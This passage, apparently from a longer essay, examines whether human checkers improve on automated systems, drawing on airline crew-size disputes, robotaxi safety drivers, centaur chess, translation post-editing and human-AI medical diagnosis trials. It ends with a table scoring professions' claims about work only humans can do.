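In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. American Airlines objected that an engineer on a DC-6 would have "nothing whatever" to do. The aircraft had no engineer's station, so he would sit on a folding seat out of reach of the controls. The board replied that he could still be an extra pair of eyes. Komons points out that this reply abandoned the rule's stated purpose of relieving the pilots of mechanical work. As with the firemen, lookout duty was used to justify a job that lacked its main task.

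The regulator had not said whether flight engineers should be mechanics or pilots, and two unions fought over the job. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted every engineer to hold a mechanic's licence, while the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted every engineer to be a pilot. In 1958 the dispute threatened to ground Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers and was about to receive its first jets.

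The pilots argued that jets would have more automatic devices and fewer mechanical parts, leaving a mechanic little to do, while the higher speed would give pilots more to do. Emergency Board No. 120's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1958) largely accepted this argument. If one of a jet's four generators failed, for example, a warning would come on and the other three would carry the load. The board noted that the Air Force flew its large jet bombers without a flight engineer. It recommended that the third crew member have enough pilot training to help with the flying and, in an emergency, to land the plane.

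The board also found that mechanics and pilots had done the third job about equally safely on the older propeller aircraft. Eastern's smaller aircraft, which carried no engineer, even seemed to have less engine trouble than its larger ones. The board rightly refused to treat this as proof, because the larger aircraft made longer climbs that strained their engines.

American Airlines and several other carriers avoided a strike by keeping their mechanics and adding a third pilot, which put four people in the cockpit. The fourth drew full pay but had no meaningful duties, and colleagues called him the "featherbird". After nearly six years of strikes and a presidential commission, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines. Soon afterwards, in 1965, the regulator replaced the weight rule with one that set crew size by workload, and it soon approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737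 for two pilots.

### Two pilots or three in 1981

ALPA now had to defend the third pilot against the same automation argument it had used against the mechanics. In 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 with a digital autopilot, for a crew of two. ALPA objected strongly, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave three outside experts 120 days to review the decision.

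ALPA argued that two pilots could reach the limit of their workload in common but unpredictable situations, that automatic systems failed more often than manufacturers claimed, and that in crowded skies a third person might spot another aircraft in time. A third person could also deal with distractions or help if a pilot fell ill. ALPA did not say that two-person aircraft were unsafe, and it conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. Evidence could in principle refute its claim about safety margins.

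*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared the accident records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

| Accidents per million | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, by departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, by departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, by flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
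| Crew-related accidents, by flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s. The last row favours three-person crews, but their flights were longer, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9 (calculated from the table). Most accidents happen near airports, so an extra hour of cruising adds little risk, and the rates per departure are the fairer comparison.

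Some evidence favoured a third crew member. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to act, the third member saw it first in 37% of cases. That is slightly more than the one-third expected if all three were equally likely to see it first, even though the third member's seat had the worst view. McLucas and colleagues gave these figures little weight because they came from voluntary, unverified reports. They also cited an official study of accidents during approach, in which the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of 12 cases.

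They dismissed an earlier airline study in which the third person had spotted the most traffic, because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the result. Pilots' general opinions were not much help either, since those used to three-person crews doubted that two people were as safe, while those used to two-person crews saw no difference.

Workload was harder to measure. The manufacturer had timed the physical tasks that pilots performed on the DC-9-80, compared them with those on the previous model, and flown realistic airline routes with simulated failures. It admitted that timing tasks does not measure mental effort. ALPA wanted crews of two and three to fly the same emergencies in a simulator, which would have been the most direct test of its claim. McLucas and colleagues rejected this because pilots and procedures varied too much for any practical experiment to isolate the effect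 of crew size, and the test never took place.

They concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third would not be justified on safety grounds. They thought the same might be true of the next generation, including the Boeing 757 and 767. ALPA's leaders had agreed to abide by the finding.

McLucas and colleagues found the accident records of two- and three-person aircraft "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that two-person aircraft were at least as safe. But the comparison rested on only 74 crew-related accidents, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the third person. Two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures, so any benefit was probably small, and airlines could spend the money on other safety measures. One such measure took over the third person's task of watching for other aircraft. From the early 1990s, American airliners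 had to carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The rate of fatal accidents fell steeply over the decades in which flight engineers disappeared, although better equipment and training explain much of that.

### From two pilots to one

Airlines and manufacturers are considering having only one pilot at the controls for some or all of a flight. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two are always at the controls. Under *extended minimum crew operations*, they would carry two, and one would rest during the cruise. In a more radical version, one pilot would fly the whole way.

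ALPA is campaigning against both under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two". It argues that two pilots check each other's actions, share the work when something goes wrong and cover for each other if one is taken ill. Supporters often cite the Airbus that lost both engines over New York in 2009. Chesley Sullenberger flew it down to the Hudson River while Jeffrey Skiles worked through the checklist for restarting the engines, and everyone survived.

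These are mostly the arguments of 1981 with a different crew size, and the association still has jobs to protect. But the old evidence does not carry over to flying with one pilot. McLucas and colleagues were reassured about illness because the remaining pilot had been able to take over. They counted ten incapacitations on two-person aircraft in 1971–80, a decade in which such aircraft made well over 10 million departures, so the rate was below one per million. At a similar rate, the roughly 40 million airline flights now made each year would include a few dozen cases. Two-pilot crews train for these emergencies, but on a single-pilot aircraft nobody on board would be flying.

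An aircraft also has no equivalent of the dead-man control, since it can't stop in midair. The nearest thing is a system that lands the aircraft by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration first certified one in 2020, for a small propeller aircraft, and a passenger can start it with a button. Making such a system reliable enough for a large airliner at a busy airport, in bad weather and with other equipment broken, is much harder.

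In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study of reduced crews that it had commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that a cruise with one pilot at the controls was as safe as one with two. They were concerned about illness, fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, the time a sleeping pilot needs to become fully alert, and the controls being left unattended during toilet breaks. The agency decided to look first at "smart cockpit" technology that could help two-pilot crews, which scheduled airlines still use.

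This is stronger support than ALPA had in 1981, partly because ALPA then had to prove that a third pilot brought a measurable benefit, whereas now those who want to remove the second pilot must prove that nothing would be lost. They have no evidence comparable to the 19 million flights, because no airline flies large passenger jets with one pilot.

The record on cross-checking is less flattering. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 airline accidents in which the crew's actions were a cause or factor. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor the flight properly or to challenge a colleague's mistake. The study shows that a second person in the cockpit may not notice what is going wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the second pilot helps, because it left out flights on which a challenge prevented an accident.

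The association's position has also hardened. In 1981 it accepted that conditions might one day make the third crew member unnecessary. Its current slogan includes no similar concession, and a reader can't tell what evidence would persuade the association to accept a single pilot.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. This is definition by remainder again, except that engineers rather than the profession define the work. The person is usually left with two duties, watching for faults and taking over when one appears, and automation makes both harder.

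People are bad at watching a machine when almost nothing happens. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't sustain effective attention for much longer than that. She observed that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

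People are more likely to miss rare things, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Most experiments on how accurate people and machines are together have people judge every case, which is easier than watching for a fault that may not occur for a year.

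Trust makes people worse at watching a machine. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2020 on volunteers who spent a month with a car that steered itself in its lane and kept its distance but needed constant supervision. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that operators in the first automated plants relied on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, and that their successors would not have them. Operators must also step in when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than the job demanded before. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

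Research on pilots supports her, with a qualification. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while switching off automatic systems. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the abilities a supervisor most needs, which are keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

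More recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the months after. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients or the workload may have changed. If using the AI reduced detection, it did so within months and among experienced doctors.

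Airlines deal with loss of skill by regularly putting pilots through simulated emergencies. This works reasonably well because the emergencies are known and the simulators are good. People who supervise other automated work seldom get comparable practice. A firm that wanted its lawyers to catch a contract program's mistakes would need to keep giving them contracts to read unaided, and somebody would have to pay for that time.

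### Safety drivers in robotaxis

Google's self-driving car project ran into the first irony around 2013, when it let employees use a car that drove itself on motorways and expected them to take over when asked. Cameras in the cars recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. The company gave up on handing control back to an ordinary driver and set out to build a car that would never need one to take over. While developing such cars, Google and its competitors employed *safety drivers*, trained staff who sat at the wheel ready to intervene.

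In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to guard against complacency, by then a well-known hazard.

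Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, began testing on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. That month it published its record from 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them with a safety driver. Whenever the safety driver had taken control, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It counted 47 collisions or contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, and expected none of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

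This test estimates how much the watcher added, which no test ever did for the firemen or the flight engineers. Waymo estimates that its safety drivers prevented 29 contacts, or one for every 210,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, one person working full-time would drive for about four years, or 8,400 hours, for each contact prevented. A job with such long gaps is very likely to produce inattention. The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulator, and the company wanted to remove the drivers, so an outside check would have been valuable.

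The later results are easier to verify because they come from real crashes. Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The comparison is with ordinary drivers, so it does not show whether a car with an attentive safety driver would do better, though the Tempe case suggests that attentive safety drivers are hard to provide.

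People still help driverless cars from a distance. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it can request help from a remote worker, who views the car's camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a path. The worker does not steer, and the software can reject the suggestion. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. California's rules for testing driverless cars also require a communication link to a remote operator.

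Under this arrangement the machine calls a person when it detects that it needs help, so nobody has to watch a screen for faults. The arrangement fails when a car makes an error it doesn't detect, because the car then sends no request. It also fails when many cars send requests at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation, and so many did that the requests queued up while cars blocked the streets.

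Suppose one remote worker serves 20 cars and each car needs help 3% of the time. The worker is then busy 60% of the time. If a power cut triples the requests, the same 20 cars need 1.8 workers, and the queue grows until the power returns.

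## Chess players, translators and screening radiologists on correcting the machine

A translator who corrects a machine's draft finds something to fix on most pages, so she has less trouble staying alert than a safety driver, who may wait years before having to intervene. But she can do harm by replacing correct translations with wrong ones. People who defend this sort of work usually argue that person and machine together do better than the machine alone, which is known as the complementarity claim.

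The strict test of a human-machine pair is whether it beats whichever of the two is better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call that result *synergy*, and they call it *human augmentation* when the pair beats only the unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can achieve augmentation by always following the advice of a machine that is better than she is. Her employer then gains nothing by involving her, unless law or ethics requires it.

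### The break-even point

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A checker reviews every answer. She corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but replaces 45 of the 900 right ones with wrong ones. That leaves 895 right, five fewer than the machine alone. If she would get 800 right on her own, a trial comparing her work with and without the machine would still show a gain of 95.

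In general, let *a* be the share of answers the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair's accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is higher than *a* only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *as*, or *s* less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. In the example, *s* had to be below 0.4 × 100/900, or about 4.4%, but it was 5%.

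The better the machine, the smaller the share of its right answers a checker can spoil and still help. Suppose a more careful checker also corrects 40% of the errors but spoils only 2% of the right answers. Over 1,000 answers from a machine that is right 90% of the time, she corrects 40 and spoils 18, a gain of 22. If the machine is right 98% of the time, she corrects 8 and spoils about 20, so the pair does worse than the machine alone, although her skill has not changed. To help, she would have to spoil fewer than 0.8% of the right answers.

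Counting every mistake equally may be unfair to the radiologist. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a radiologist who catches one missed cancer and raises up to nine extra false alarms still reduces the total harm. But, as with the forecasters' hard cases, somebody has to set those weights before seeing the results.

### Centaur chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each used a chess program, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, so the programs had removed most of his advantage.

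From 2005, organisers of online *freestyle* tournaments let people enter alone or with any number of computers, and let computers enter unaided. Players called the mixed teams *centaurs*. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big event with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. In the *New York Review of Books* in 2010, Kasparov wrote that he thought the amateurs had won because they were good at directing their programs. He concluded that a weak player with a good method of using computers could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse method.

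Several economists took this as a model for work in general. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used the story in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and Tyler Cowen discussed freestyle chess at length in *Average Is Over* (2013), where he predicted that people who worked well with machines would prosper. The evidence at the time supported them. In a 2014 freestyle event, centaurs won 53 games and unaided programs won 42.

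By 2017, AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The programs of 2005 calculated far better than any person but misjudged some blocked or quiet positions that a strong player could recognise. Different programs also had different weaknesses, so a person could compare their suggestions and look harder where they disagreed. Better programs made fewer such mistakes, and another program can do the comparing. Correspondence players may still consult computers, but nearly all games at the top level are now draws, which leaves little room for a person to add anything.

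Centaurs, teams of a human and a chess program, beat computers playing alone for about a dozen years after the first freestyle tournaments. Kasparov's claim that the teams were stronger was true when he made it, and the tournaments tested it fairly. The mistake was to base career advice on that result, because it applied to the programs of one decade and careers last about forty years.

### Translators and post-editing

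In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. In his example, a boy is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, though current systems translate the sentence correctly. He proposed that people and machines share the job.

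American officials asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) whether machine translation was worth paying for. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. It also looked at *post-editing*, in which a person corrects the machine's draft. Researchers at Georgetown University had resorted to post-editing in 1962, and it had taken slightly longer and cost more than translation by a person alone. The committee also found no shortage of translators, and American funding for research on machine translation then largely stopped.

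By 2013, machine translation was good enough to help professional translators. Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning at Stanford had professionals translate from English into Arabic, French and German, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a Google Translate draft. Editing a draft was faster than translating from scratch and produced better translations, though the unedited drafts were still clearly worse than the professionals' own work.

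Translators were unsure whether correcting machine output counted as translation. The International Organization for Standardization's 2015 standard for translation services excludes corrected machine output, and the organization issued a separate standard for post-editing in 2017. In position papers of the late 2010s, the International Federation of Translators, an umbrella body for national associations, accepted machine translation as a tool. It expected translators' work to change but held that clients would still need a professional wherever quality mattered. In 2021 AudioVisual Translators Europe, which represents subtitlers, published a manifesto asking for tools that subtitlers control rather than drafts they have to fix. Its members had found that repairing a bad draft can take as long as starting again, and that agencies paid less for it.

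Agencies commonly pay for post-editing at between half and three-quarters of the full rate per word. Suppose a translator used to produce 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, earning $250. She now gets 5 cents a word for correcting machine drafts and manages 4,000 words a day, so she earns $200. At that pace, five translators can do the work of eight. If clients order enough extra translation, all eight keep their jobs, though at lower daily pay. This is true even if she improves every page of the draft, as she may well do.

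Surveys and employment figures are consistent with this. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets by how much people there used Google Translate. They estimated that without it there would have been about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023, although the number of translators still grew. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for interpreters and translators would grow by 20% over ten years, and two years later it projected 2%.

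Translators' work has shrunk along with its price. Agencies use software to estimate which sentences are likely to be wrong and send only those to a person, while online marketplaces publish machine-translated reviews and listings that nobody has checked. Some work remains because of rules, such as the US health department's 2024 requirement that a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts, including those that affect a patient's rights. Literary translators argue that readers want a person's interpretation of a book, but this is a claim about preference and applies to a small part of the market.

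The federation was therefore right that translators would not disappear, but its claim that quality needs a human is hard to test because it did not define quality. A buyer could test a narrower version by having bilingual readers compare raw and corrected machine translations without knowing which was which. If they could not tell the difference in instruction manuals, for example, the correction would no longer be worth paying for.

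### Experiments that include the machine alone

Vaccaro and colleagues did the largest early check of the complementarity claim across fields. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and drew 370 comparisons from them. To combine results measured in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of −0.5 means half a standard deviation worse.

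Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

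Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

Most of those studies predate language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. On average, human-AI pairs again beat unaided people, by 0.53, but even with better machines they still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers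 and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, and the difference is now statistically significant, though it may partly reflect other features of those experiments.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general form of the break-even condition and applied it to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the studies. The table gives the accuracy of each and the number of times clinicians overruled the AI rightly and wrongly.

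| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
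| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either did alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the results of the other four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts for bleeding risk suggest a different problem. Clinicians kept their answer 410 of the 485 times they were right and the AI was wrong, and 649 of the 1,025 times they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their answer at a higher rate when they were right, but not by enough to make up for how often they were wrong.

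### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Many medical trials still measure only augmentation, meaning how much AI improves physicians' performance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answers. These led them to correct 110 of their own wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To find out whether the physicians also improved on the AI's answers, one would have to count the AI's mistakes that they caught.

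The best-known trial to test the AI alone as well is reported in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors who could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors with ordinary references, and did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. A common explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use GPT-4.

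Some of the same researchers then built a version meant to work as a partner. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The system compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they gave their diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. The better design had closed most of the gap with the AI alone, but the doctors still did not measurably improve on its score.

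The system's second opinion was less independent than it looked. When the doctor went first, all three of her diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly separate list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was probably following the doctor, and it is unlikely to catch her mistakes if it repeats her diagnoses.

Wider reviews support this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found in 52 clinical studies that human-AI teams rarely outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that people working with a language model had no consistent advantage over the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary.

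*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026 by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, bases a forecast on this evidence. The physician Robert Wachter had argued in a book that physicians with AI would provide the best care, and that AI on its own would be medicine's "economy class". The essay reverses that ranking for work such as diagnosis and prescribing. Its main evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis, in which adding a person to a machine that outperformed them made the results worse.

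They give two reasons, according to Medical Economics. The first is algorithm aversion. In about three-quarters of the studies on it, people overrode advice from software even after hearing that the software was more accurate, and highly trained experts did so most. The second is that doctors who rely on AI lose skill, as the endoscopists in Poland may have done. They also point to chess, and cite a trial in which diabetic patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. Part of that advantage probably comes from how often a machine can check in with a patient, rather than from its judgement.

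The forecast is plausible for tasks where AI is already well ahead, but it goes further than the meta-analysis supports. In nearly all those experiments, the person made the final decision after receiving a complete answer from the machine, so they provide little evidence about doctors who do different parts of the work from the AI. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients, and that in a few studies physicians still matched or beat the AI. Two of them also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Sumant Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with improving quality of care. Few of the trials on either side followed patients to see whether they got better, which researchers in Ranji's field would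 want to know.

### From two radiologists to about one

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from a system in which nobody checks every answer. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard or to screening in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

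Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones a reader missed, were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That difference could easily be chance, but the trial mainly tested whether AI support did at least about as well, and the result met that standard. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

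Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight still went to a second radiologist. A programme that needed 100 full-time readers would need about 56. Few hospitals will lay off the other 44 while radiologists are scarce. Jessie Gommers told AJMC that the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and shorten patients' waits.

The trial is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human reader. It had no group in which AI read alone, so it doesn't show whether they need a human reader at all. Researchers could test that by having AI alone read the lowest-risk mammograms and checking whether more cancers than usual appeared before the next screening. If not, the case for keeping a human reader for those mammograms would rest on the law or on what women want.

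### When a checker helps

A checker is most likely to help where she is at least as good as the machine when working alone, as with the birds and the colorectal videos. Otherwise, she needs to be better than the machine on some identifiable kind of case, and those cases have to be sent to her. The Swedish radiologists reserved second readings for the riskiest mammograms, and Waymo's remote workers respond only when a car sends a request. Both arrangements keep people from changing the machine's correct answers in routine cases.

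It also helps if a doctor decides before seeing the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined separate diagnoses from doctors and AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. A rule combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI. Clinics would find this costly, since somebody has to pay for several independent opinions.

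A checker can also learn when to overrule the machine, but only if she finds out whether she or the machine was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in experiments where people learned the correct answers afterwards. AI explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't, perhaps because a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is right.

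In practice, feedback is often missing. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system after it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that it was usually right or grown used to agreeing, and the records would look the same either way. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed a great deal, they can't all have been near the best rejection rate.

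Even a well-placed checker may help only for a time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to replace the person. The more the two rely on the same information, the shorter this period is, because people mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Chess has already passed through this period, while forecasters may still be in it when predicting the strength of hurricanes.

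*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. The same people got 55.5% right without it, and using it helped them even on questions that it could not answer itself. Much stronger models are now available, and the experiment would need repeating with one of them to show whether people still add anything.

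## Whether the redefinitions predicted later automation

The redefinitions mostly did not predict later automation. Twelve of the claims that occupations or their leading members made about the human part of their work are at least ten years old. Six of these have proved wrong about what machines can do, and only one has clearly held. The claims better predicted whether people would still do the work, since people still do the task in seven of the twelve cases. The one that held, the locomotive firemen's claim that diesels needed a human lookout, didn't save most of their jobs.

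### Scoring the claims

A claim is scored only if it has a date and names a task. American journalists' turn to objectivity in the 1920s is not scored because objectivity is a standard, not a task.

Each claim is then marked as held, failed, pending or too vague, with separate marks for machine ability, use and jobs. A claim holds on ability if machines can't do the task as well as the people who normally do it or, for a complementarity claim, if human and machine together still beat the machine alone. It holds on use if people still do the task in ordinary practice, and on jobs if employment in the occupation hasn't fallen since the claim was made. A single mark would mislead because the three often differ. In radiology, judging by employment alone would suggest that the sceptics of 2016 were right about everything, while judging by test scores alone would suggest that hospitals had stopped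 hiring radiologists.

A dash means the question doesn't apply or good figures are lacking. The last column gives the number of years from the claim to its first failure of any kind.

| Claim | Date | Kind | Ability | Use | Jobs | Years to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters must improve on the computer's forecast or service suffers (Snellman) | 1977 | Complementarity | Failed, ordinary weather | Held | – | 26 |
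| Forecasters keep rare, severe events (Harold Brooks) | 1990s | Capability | Failed on hurricane tracks, held on sudden strengthening | Held | – | About 30 |
| Forecasters improve the first 60 hours for 10–20 more years (The Weather Company) | 2015 | Complementarity | Pending | Held | – | – |
| Doctors diagnose, computers supply lists (Miller and Masarie) | 1990 | Capability | Failed on written cases | Held | Held | 35 |
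| Doctor with AI beats either alone (American Medical Association) | 2018 | Complementarity | Failed on written cases | Held | Held | 6 |
| Physicians supply discernment that technology can't (same) | 2026 | Capability | Too vague | Held | Held | – |
| Patients need human connection (same) | 2026 | Preference | – | Pending | Held | – |
| AI should not decide on care by itself (same) | 2026 | Authority | – | Failed in Utah | Held | 0 |
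| Radiologists keep interpretation when software reads scans (Jha and Topol) | 2016 | Capability | Pending | Held | Held | – |
| AI can't replicate empathy (Topol Review) | 2019 | Capability | Failed in writing | Pending | – | 6 |
| Pharmacists take responsibility for results of treatment (Hepler and Strand) | 1990 | Capability | Pending | Failed, for lack of pay | – | 20 |
| Experts must pose significant new questions (Leiden Declaration) | 2026 | Capability | Pending | Held | – | – |
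| Credit in mathematics belongs to humans (same) | 2026 | Authority | – | Failed | – | Under 1 |
| Specification, design and testing are the hard core of software (Frederick Brooks) | 1986 | Capability | Pending | Held for specification | Held | – |
| No machine can exercise a lawyer's judgement (English law partner) | 2018–20 | Capability | Too vague | Held | – | – |
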